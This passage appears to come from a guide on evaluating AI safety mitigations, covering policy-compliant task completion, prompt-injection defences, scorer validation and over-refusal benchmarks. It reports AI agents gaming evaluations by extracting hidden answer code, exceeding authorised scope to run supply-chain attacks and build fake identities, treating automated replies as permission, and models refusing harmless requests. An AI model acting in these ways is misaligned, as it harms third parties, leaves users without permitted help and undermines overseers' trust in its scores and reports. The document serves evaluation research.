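Completion under policy is the joint pass rate applied to actions. It counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although the completion rate hardly changed.

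The three agents came in the same order on both measures, but this needn't happen. Here are invented results for two agents that update a company's customer database:

| Result per 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 27 | 36 |
| Completed, rule broken | 33 | 9 |
| Not completed, no rule broken | 22 | 35 |
| Not completed, rule broken | 18 | 20 |
| Completion rate | 60% | 45% |
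| Completion under policy | 27% | 36% |
| Tasks with a broken rule | 51% | 29% |

Agent A would lead a leaderboard that ranked agents by completion. Agent B does more work that the company can accept.

The last row matters because completion under policy doesn't count harm in failed tasks. An agent that deletes 50 records and then gives up scores zero for that task, the same as an agent that stops and asks for help. Levy and colleagues therefore also report a *risk ratio* for each type of rule, which is the number of violations, including those in failed tasks, divided by the number of rules of that type.

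The share of completed tasks that break no rule can also be misleading. For WebVoyager, the weakest of the three agents, this share was about 80% (10.3% out of 12.8%), compared with about 59% for the strongest (20% out of 34%). Levy and colleagues think this is because WebVoyager seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply, not because it was more careful.

Their main results count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it understates harm, because records deleted on the first attempt stay deleted even if the second succeeds. When the strongest agent had to succeed without a violation on all three attempts, its score dropped from 20% to 5%. The risk of a violation also grows with the number of runs, by the same arithmetic as for repeated toxic continuations. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs, and the runs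 are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 27% for three runs and 88% for twenty, which is the more relevant figure for a company that runs the same task every day.

### Defences that cost useful work

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Spotlighting marks all tool output as untrusted. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that checks each tool's output and replaces all of it with a notice if it detects an injection. The other two defences train the agent against a second model that plays the attacker. In static adversarial training the attacker stays the same, while in AgentSafeEvo, the researchers' own method, the attacker and the agent both keep learning. The figures are averages over three runs.

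| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 53.6% |
| Spotlighting | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 16.4% | 47.4% |
| Static adversarial training | 6.7% | 61.4% |
| AgentSafeEvo | 6.2% | 66.5% |

Over 629 cases, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the number of successful attacks by about 36 and the number of completed tasks by about 40. The agent probably completed fewer tasks because Prompt Guard 2 discards the whole tool output. For example, an electricity bill that a criminal has tampered with still contains the amount the user owes, and the agent needs to see that amount to pay it. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that a different detector raised too many false alarms and considerably reduced benign utility, although several other defences increased it.

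A developer could easily have missed that Prompt Guard 2 reduced useful work under attack. Wang and colleagues also ran three tests of general ability, and the filter made little difference to any of them. Accuracy at calling functions was 66.0% with the filter and 66.1% without it, and the other two scores rose slightly. The loss appeared only where the filter had something to remove, so the evaluator has to measure useful work under attack as well as on ordinary tasks.

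The agent with the lowest attack success rate can also be worse at completing tasks. On Agent-SafetyBench, another safety benchmark, one variant of AgentSafeEvo had an attack success rate of 14.1%, against 17.8% for the full method. But the variant solved only 29.1% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, while the full method solved 43.7%.

Training on both axes requires choosing how much weight to give each. Wang and colleagues gave the agent +1 for a safe run and −1 for an unsafe one, then added +1 if it met the user's legitimate requests and −1 if it didn't. An agent that refuses to pay a legitimate bill therefore gets the same score, 0, as one that pays the bill and leaks the bank statement, though most bank customers would consider the leak worse.

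Small trade-offs between defences may be due to chance. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, a Llama model's attack success rate fell from 0.91% to 0.00% after one extra stage of training, and its utility under attack fell from 31.8% to 28.2%. The researchers call this trading a little utility for a little security. But the 95% confidence intervals for utility overlap (27.0% to 37.0% before the extra training and 23.3% to 33.3% after), so the evidence that the training lowered utility is weak.

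The results also depend on whether the attacks adapt to the system being tested, as they do in *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that reports both axes. With a filter called PIGuard, DeepSeek-v4-Pro had an attack success rate of 0.0% against a fixed attack, but its success on tasks without any attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter, more often than the fixed attack did without it.

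An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on how much the user leaves it to decide. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open and 13.9% when the request specified everything. A benchmark with only precise requests would understate the risk to people who write requests like "deal with this for me".

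### When the agent cheats on the test

An agent can also break the rules of the evaluation, which makes its quality score hard to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

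METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the most generous scoring method, the model appears able to do tasks more than 20 times as long as under the strictest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the choice of scoring method also affects the ranking. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

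Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. It can also misrepresent a mitigation's effect. Suppose a baseline agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. After a developer trains it not to cheat, it solves 6 of those 20 tasks honestly and fails the other 14.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Baseline | Mitigated agent |
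|---|---|---|
| As success | 70/100 = 70% | 56/100 = 56% |
| Left out | 50/80 = 62.5% | 56/100 = 56% |
| As failure | 50/100 = 50% | 56/100 = 56% |

The mitigated agent solves more tasks honestly, but two of the three scoring rules make it look worse. Excluding attempts with cheating inflates the baseline's score because it removes 20 tasks that the agent couldn't or didn't solve honestly. The evaluator should count cheating as failure on the quality axis and report the share of attempts with cheating (20% before the mitigation and 0% after) on a separate harm axis.

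METR's estimate is only as accurate as its detection of cheating. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator has to keep both the same when comparing a mitigated agent with its baseline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had also found cheating, in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

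### Harm that nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI published results on whether agents attack targets without authorisation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test, in which agents worked on a security evaluation inside a simulation. In some runs, an agent went outside the scope of its task and completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

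The agents had no internet access and touched no live systems. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often the released product would do this in ordinary use. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

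The 29.2% figure is a baseline for evaluating a mitigation. Measuring the classifiers' effect would require the same runs with the classifiers on. AISI did try another mitigation, rewording the instructions to explicitly limit the agent to a list of local systems. Even then, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that, in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security rules. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as reporting that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be right, because an agent may respect a clearly marked boundary in one test but justify an exception in another after its earlier attempts have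 failed. Neither rate measures how often an agent goes out of scope in general, so evaluators should report the scenario along with the rate.

AISI's transcripts also show a weakness in rules about consent. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In ST-WebAgentBench, a simulated user approves every request, and the scorer checks whether the agent asked in the required words. Astra could look like the most careful of the three models under that kind of check. A better check would sometimes have the simulated user refuse or give a vague answer, then score what the agent did next.

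Unrequested harm has also occurred outside simulations. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had run a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unauthorised action. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities to try to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. The benchmark's ordinary score measures only whether the agent solves the challenge, so it would not have recorded any of these actions.

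AgentDojo can check whether an attacker's goal was met, and ST-WebAgentBench can check whether a rule was broken, because their designers wrote those goals and rules. Nobody can write a check for an action they haven't thought of. AISI found that information about past incidents helps evaluators look for related behaviour, but it considers detecting new kinds of failure an open technical problem. For now, an evaluator can have people read a sample of complete transcripts from both the baseline and the mitigated agent, including runs where the agent finished its task and passed every check. If the readers find a new kind of harm, the evaluator can write a check for it and rescore all the runs of both agents.

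## Checking that the scorer is right

Every harm rate depends on a scorer, and scorers make mistakes. A scorer's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. A scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones.

An evaluator has to check the scorer on outputs from the baseline and the mitigated model. If both figures were the same for the two models, the scorer would at least show which was less harmful. But they may differ because mitigations change how a model writes. A model with safety training may apologise more or add warnings, and many scorers react to such changes even when the harmful content is still there.

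### What each kind of scorer detects

| Scorer | What it detects well | Cost | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or word list | Exact strings, such as a phone number or a listed slur | Almost nothing | Insults made of innocent words, harmless uses of listed words |
| Toxicity classifier | Text that resembles the abuse in its training data | Very little | Other definitions of harm, other dialects and settings |
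| Judge model | Harm that depends on the request or on a written definition | One model call per output | Misleading style, empty promises to help, outputs it refuses to grade |
| Human raters | Meaning in context | Wages and time | Dialects and subjects they don't know, harms on which people disagree |

Automated verdicts cost far less than human labels. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, collected more than 23,000 verdicts from seven automated judges for under $10. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) needed 6,642 human labels, so its research team wrote 2,370 themselves and obtained the rest through a labelling company.

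*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 20 scorers on the same set of replies. Each harmful request came with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Of the harmless replies, three were safe responses that declined, warned or redirected the user, three answered a different question, and two were useless, such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it. A scorer earned half the credit for a request if it rated all four harmful replies above the three safe ones. It earned full credit if it also rated them above the other five, and three quarters if that second comparison was a tie.

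| Kind of scorer | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Harmfulness classifier | 0.112 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with four different prompts | 0.507 | 0.750 |
| Similarity to a sample harmful answer | 0.151 | 0.823 |

This test is strict because a scorer can lose all the credit for a request by rating one harmful reply badly. A score of 0.613 therefore doesn't mean 61% accuracy. The phrase searches did so badly because they treat a reply as harmless if it contains words typical of a refusal. One such word, "illegal", appeared in about 15% of the harmful replies.

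The best scorer was ROUGE, an old metric that counts how many words of a sample answer appear in the reply. Yang and colleagues say this challenges the belief that language models are the best judges of harm. But ROUGE needs a harmful sample answer for every request, and the test only measured how well it ranked replies. To get a harm rate, an evaluator would also have to choose a cutoff score.

The judge models recognised refusals well but overrated the harm of replies that promised help and gave none. Even with a grading prompt that said to treat such replies as safe, GPT-4o gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. If a mitigation made a model stop after "Sure, here is a guide", this judge's scores would show almost no improvement.

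Yang and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. This definition suits requests for help with a crime, but it can miss insults, which can hurt someone without being useful to anybody. This ranking is therefore a poor guide for a newspaper choosing a scorer to detect abusive summaries.

### A classifier outside its original setting

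Perspective API shows what can go wrong when evaluators use a scorer designed for another purpose. Its developers trained it on online comments, including some from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, that people had labelled according to their own reactions. They meant it to help human moderators and give commenters feedback. Rauh and colleagues examined what changes when evaluators apply it to text from a language model.

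The first problem is that evaluators can't change the classifier's definition of toxicity, so a benchmark that uses the classifier inherits a definition written for comment sections. The classifier also scores each comment without the article or thread around it, and its scores may be a poor measure of toxicity in text that differs from comments in length, topic or style. For example, it might give a long story a high score because of one offensive word, regardless of how the story uses it.

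Different norms also apply to human comments and model output. A moderation tool has to weigh commenters' freedom of speech against the need to protect readers, but a model has no such freedom to protect. People may accept a reclaimed slur from a member of the group it refers to, but a model can't belong to that group. A threshold that is reasonable for human comments could therefore be too lenient for a chatbot.

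Rauh and colleagues call this a *portability trap*, Selbst and colleagues' term for mistakenly assuming that a tool built for one social setting will work in another. Perspective API's documentation lists automated moderation as a use to avoid. The classifier can still be a useful first check, but human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues showed that it is less useful after a strong mitigation.

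### When a judge model gives no grade

In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues tested four possible judges for HELM Safety by having them grade replies from Databricks' DBRX model to HarmBench's harmful requests. GPT-4o graded all the replies, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each graded 99.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, mostly because it refused. Llama's few failures were badly formatted grades.

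The researchers chose this combination of model and test because it had caused the most failures, so 72.8% is close to a worst case. The results also depend on the material. Kaiyom and colleagues cite work by Balachandran and colleagues in which Gemini refused to label 51.9% of toxic content and GPT-4o refused to label 2%.

Missing grades can bias a comparison because judges tend to refuse to grade the worst replies. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, a baseline model writes 60 that are extremely abusive and 40 that are mildly abusive, and the judge refuses to grade the 60. If the evaluator leaves them out, the measured harm rate is 40/940, or 4.3%. A mitigation then makes those 60 replies milder, so that they are still abusive but the judge grades them. The measured harm rate rises to 100/1,000, or 10%, although the mitigation has made the model less abusive.

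Newer judges may refuse less often. An evaluator can check by counting the missing grades for each version of the model, and a person can grade the outputs the judge didn't grade.

### How style sways a judge

Models often apologise when they decline a request, so a judge model may treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judge models two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the start. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. In a more realistic test with replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points.

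This matters for mitigations because safety training could make a model apologise more without making it less harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to sway. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Style can also hide harm from a judge when the reply contains no apology. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies in other styles, then asked people to label them again. The human labels hardly changed, but when the replies read like stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. These figures are rough because there were only 50 harmful replies, but a difference of 12 replies is hard to dismiss. Another judge, LLaMA Guard 3, missed two of the harmful replies in their original style and one in the story style.

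More recent evidence also shows large differences between judges. Zhou and colleagues added fixed sentences before or after otherwise unchanged replies. Verdicts from most of their eight scorers barely changed, but one addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. When the judges scored the same replies three times, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the original replies varied in only 0.5% of cases, so chance can't explain the change.

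When Zhou and colleagues changed the grading prompt to tell GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only harmful content that someone could act on, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. The original prompt had already told the model to grade content rather than tone, so evaluators have to test whether an instruction works.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that a judge that works on one model's outputs may fail on another's. In its tests, judges' accuracy under deliberate attack was close to chance. But people had labelled only outputs that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge. The results are a good reason to recheck a judge after a mitigation, but they don't estimate its accuracy on ordinary outputs.

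### Human raters and disputed harms

Evaluators usually check automated scorers against people, but people disagree too. The percentage of cases in which two raters agree can be misleading, because raters who call almost everything harmful will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If two raters each call 90% of replies harmful, their chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they actually agree on 88% of replies, κ is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

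Judge models can agree with people about equally often but have very different values of κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable AI behaviour, the judge model and human raters agreed 86.7% of the time, with a κ of 0.71. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, a judge model agreed with experts up to 86.8% of the time, but κ was never above 0.39.

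Agreement between human raters is a sensible standard for a judge. In *EUDAIMONIA*, κ between human raters was 0.76, only slightly higher than between the judge and people. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), which used 80 examples, judges and people gave a model's reasoning the same severity grade 84.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 80.9% of the time. On tests like these, a good judge may be about as reliable as one more human rater. But high overall agreement doesn't show that the judge makes the same errors before and after a mitigation.

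Raters may disagree because they are careless, because the definition of harm is vague, or because they dispute whether something is harmful. A majority vote would hide that dispute. Suppose five people rate 1,000 replies from each model. All five call 40 of the baseline's replies harmful, and they disagree about another 60. For the mitigated model, these numbers are 10 and 80. The share of replies that everyone calls harmful has fallen from 4% to 1%, but the share that at least one person calls harmful has only fallen from 10% to 9%. The evaluator should report both shares and check whether ratings differ by the raters' language, background or experience of the harm.

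Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, studied such differences for answers that a second model had rewritten to remove harm. Their 57 raters all worked for the same multinational company. The raters preferred the rewritten answer to the original in 66.8% of comparisons, but the result depended on the criterion:

| Criterion | Preferred the rewritten answer |
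|---|---|
| Fairness | 88% |
| Removing harm | 66% |
| Relevance | 63% |
| Preserving the original meaning | 51% |

Opinions also varied by topic. On removing harm, 98% preferred the rewritten answer about moral values and 90% preferred the one about self-defence, but only 9% preferred the one about patriotism. All three figures are at least 24 percentage points away from the 66% average. Each comes from a single example, so the results may not hold for other answers on the same topics.

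When judging fairness, people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to prefer the rewritten answers. Candello and colleagues report a difference of 85%, which must refer to odds rather than probability because 88% of all choices favoured the rewrite. They found no significant effect of first language when they combined all four criteria.

Presentation also affects people's ratings. The raters trusted answers with typing or punctuation errors less, and they scored the rewritten answers lower after seeing the originals. Candello and colleagues think the comparison made them more critical. An evaluator therefore has to show raters the same amount of context for both versions of a model, or the ratings may differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

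### Labelling a sample from both versions

To validate a scorer, the evaluator needs people to label outputs from the baseline and the mitigated model. At least two people should label each output independently, using the scorer's definition of harm, without knowing which model produced the output or the scorer's result. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used three raters who were shown neither, although they were co-authors and so knew what the paper was investigating.

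The sample used to check the scorer has to include outputs that the scorer marked safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but can't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed, since nobody labelled the outputs it marked safe.

If harm is rare, a simple random sample will contain few harmful outputs, so evaluators often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged ones. They then have to weight the two groups, as with the newspaper's two sets of articles:

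true rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here f is the share of all outputs that the scorer flags, a is the share of flagged outputs that people call harmful, and b is the share of unflagged outputs that people call harmful.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows why the weighting matters. The researchers labelled 200 replies from models without safety training and from versions with two kinds of it. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had called 100 of the replies unsafe and 100 safe, and it agreed with the human labels on 93% of them. Of the replies it had called unsafe, 99 were harmful, so a is 0.99. Of those it had called safe, 13 were harmful, so b is 0.13. The researchers concluded that their harm rates were mild underestimates.

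That is reasonable if the judge flags half of the replies, because the true rate would be 56%. But if it flags only 5%, the same formula gives 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.13 = 17.3%, more than three times the reported rate. The true rate for a model with safety training is probably lower, since most of the 13 misses may have come from the untrained models. To find out, the evaluator has to estimate a and b separately for each version.

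A scorer's error rate can also differ between categories of harm. The judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) were each more sensitive to some categories than to others, though their scores generally showed the same trends when averaged over many outputs. An evaluator who reports fraud and self-harm separately should therefore validate the scorer on each.

### Correcting the harm rate

Once the evaluator knows a scorer's sensitivity and specificity, she can estimate the true harm rate. The scorer flags some harmful outputs correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so for a true rate r

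flagged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. The "true" rate is the rate the human raters would have found, so the correction can't resolve disagreements among the raters.

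Suppose a scorer flags 12% of outputs before a mitigation and 5% after it. The table shows the corrected rates in two cases, one where the scorer works equally well before and after the mitigation, and one where the mitigation changes the model's style so that the scorer misses more harm.

| Version | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.09/0.87 = 10.3% |
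| Mitigated, same sensitivity | 5% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.02/0.87 = 2.3% |
| Mitigated, lower sensitivity | 5% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.02/0.57 = 3.5% |

The flagged rate fell by 58%. If the scorer is equally sensitive on both versions, the true rate fell by more, 78%, because false alarms make up more than half of the remaining flags. With the lower sensitivity, the true rate fell by 66%. The mitigation works in either case. It would have had no effect if the scorer's sensitivity on its outputs were about 0.22, and the evaluator can check that figure against the human labels.

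The corrected harm rate is uncertain, especially when harm is rare. If people label 200 harmless outputs and the scorer passes 97% of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 94% to 99%. In the example with unchanged sensitivity, the mitigated model's true rate would be zero if specificity were 95% and 3.4% if it were 98%. With 1,000 harmless outputs, the interval for specificity would narrow to about 96% to 98%. The confidence interval for the harm rate has to account for this uncertainty as well as chance variation in the outputs.

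Using one version's error rates for both versions can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting with separate error rates gave an estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

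Fiedler's example concerns right and wrong answers rather than harm, and a model may differ less from its mitigated version than Gemma does from Qwen. But the same thing can happen whenever a scorer is less accurate on one version than the other. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the scorer distinguishes the two kinds of answer, and for Gemma it was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model, along with the difference between them and confidence intervals for both. If it is close to zero for either version, the evaluator needs a better scorer or enough human labels to estimate the harm rate without a scorer.

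## Measuring what the mitigation costs

An evaluator with a scorer she can trust can estimate how much harm a mitigation prevents, but she also has to find out what else it changed. A *side effect* is any change on an axis that the developer did not intend to change. She measures side effects by comparing the system with its baseline, and the hard part is choosing prompts on which they would appear.

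### Refusing harmless requests

A model with strong safety training may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". Ordinary quality benchmarks rarely reveal this over-refusal, since few of their questions sound dangerous.

XSTest, a 2023 test set included in HELM Safety, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 200 harmful prompts that resemble them. A question about killing a computer process has a counterpart about killing a person. A model should refuse only the second, but one that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both. Evaluators need both sets of prompts because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score if tested only on the harmless ones.

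Later test sets are larger. OR-Bench has about 80,000 model-generated prompts that are meant to be harmless. An evaluator should check a sample, because some may be harmful, and a model is right to refuse those. FalseReject has a test set of about 1,200 prompts and also supplies examples for training models to answer such requests. A model trained on those examples will probably do better on FalseReject than with real users.

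Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured over-refusal in whole conversations. They simulated users who pursued a goal over several messages, in 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios. They compared existing safety classifiers with their own system, TrajSafe, a small model that reads each message before the chatbot answers. If TrajSafe detects a problem, it gives the chatbot a specific instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose. The classifiers trigger only a standard warning to the chatbot. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

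| Safeguard | Harmful conversations with a harmful answer | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard | 29.5% | 55.5% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% |

GPT-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, prevented many harmful answers but raised the number of harmless conversations with a refusal from 13 to 81. With TrajSafe, the number was 17. GPT-oss-safeguard flagged only 23% of the messages in harmless conversations, but one mistaken warning can be enough to cause a refusal. Evaluators should therefore say whether an over-refusal rate is per message or per conversation.

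The comparison favours TrajSafe, because Guo and colleagues trained it on conversations they had built in the same way as the test. They also tried it on harmful tasks from an unrelated benchmark, AgentHarm, where it still did better than GPT-oss-safeguard (15.4% of conversations were harmful, against 32.7%). That test had no harmless conversations, so it couldn't measure over-refusal.

The share of ordinary requests that a chatbot would refuse depends on both these rates and how many ordinary requests sound dangerous. Suppose 3% of harmless requests sound dangerous, and a mitigation raises the refusal rate on those from 9% to 55%. The extra refusals come to 0.03 × 46%, or about 1.4% of all harmless requests. That may be tolerable for a general chatbot, but a pharmacy's chatbot would refuse a larger share because many more of its questions sound dangerous.

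### Answers that are neither compliance nor refusal

In 2025 OpenAI introduced *safe completions* with GPT-5. Earlier safety training had mostly taught models to choose between complying and refusing. The new training instead rewards an answer for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. Guo and colleagues credit this idea to a paper by Yuan and colleagues. If a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous together, a model might explain what to keep apart and why, but leave out quantities and methods.

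A score that only counts refusals can't handle such answers. Here are invented results for 100 requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose:

| Answer | Trained to comply or refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 10 |
| Answer without harmful detail | 32 | 84 |
| Answer with harmful detail | 8 | 6 |

A harm benchmark that counts every refusal as a success would lower the model's score from 60% to 10%, even though the model now gives fewer harmful answers. An over-refusal test would count the drop of 50 refusals as an improvement even if most of the 84 answers were too vague to help anyone.

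The scorer therefore has to judge whether the answer contains harmful detail and, separately, whether it meets a legitimate user's need. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) moves towards this by reporting both how often a model failed to refuse, detected by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and how often a judge model found that the answer complied unsafely. Neither figure measures usefulness. Even a sensible alternative to refusal can inconvenience legitimate users, because those who have to explain a harmless purpose wait longer for an answer.

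### Four axes on the same models

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) measures over-refusal and general ability along with two kinds of harm. The paper considers companies that download models others have *fine-tuned*, or trained further for a task such as coding. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's original safeguards, and the company may not have the money or data to repeat the safety training.

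Their repair uses the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers with which it represents text internally. They ran the original, safety-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts, averaged its activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that separates the two kinds of prompt. They then changed some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices:

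new W = W + λ v (vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2 that part grows by a fifth, and with λ = 1 it doubles. A single patch fits every model fine-tuned from the same original.

Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Five cover harmful requests in general, five cover cyber misuse, three cover over-refusal, and two cover general ability (MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks). Every axis runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better, so a model that answered every harmless prompt would score 100 for over-refusal. The mild patch uses λ = 0.2 and a separate direction for each layer of the model, while the strong patch uses λ = 1 and one direction for all layers.

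| Models | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small Llama models, no patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| The same, mild patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Four small Qwen models, no patch | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, mild patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |
| The same, strong patch | 77.0 | 86.8 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 44.4 |

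The strong patch improved the Qwen models' cyber score by nearly 27 points, but it also made them refuse about 95% of the harmless prompts and cut their general ability score by more than half. The average still rose by 1.1 points. The mild patch reduced both harms less, but it worsened over-refusal by only about 2 points.

The Llama models' general ability score stayed at 7.3 with the patch, which is weak evidence that the patch did no damage. A model that guessed on MMLU (25%) and got nothing right on the reasoning tasks would average about 12.5. The Llama models scored below that even without the patch, so their scores could not fall much further. Han and Takahashi themselves use larger models to assess general ability. On four models with 27 billion parameters, which scored 43.0 for general ability without the patch, safety rose by 5.6 points and cyber misuse improved by 3.1. Over-refusal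 worsened by 7.6 and general ability fell by 2.5, so the average dropped slightly.

The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict of three judge models, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of the items, and no human labelled a sample. With one judge instead of three, some of the safety gains became losses.

Two earlier repairs were also tested on the Llama models, and they would look about equally good on the safety tests alone. SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but worsened over-refusal by 13.8 points and general ability by 6.2 points. RESTA, which adds the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and a deliberately unsafe copy, raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly improved over-refusal.

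### The alignment tax

An *alignment tax* is the general ability a model loses through safety training or similar methods. The phrase became common after OpenAI reported in 2022 that training GPT-3 to follow instructions had lowered its scores on several public language tests, and that mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered much of the loss.

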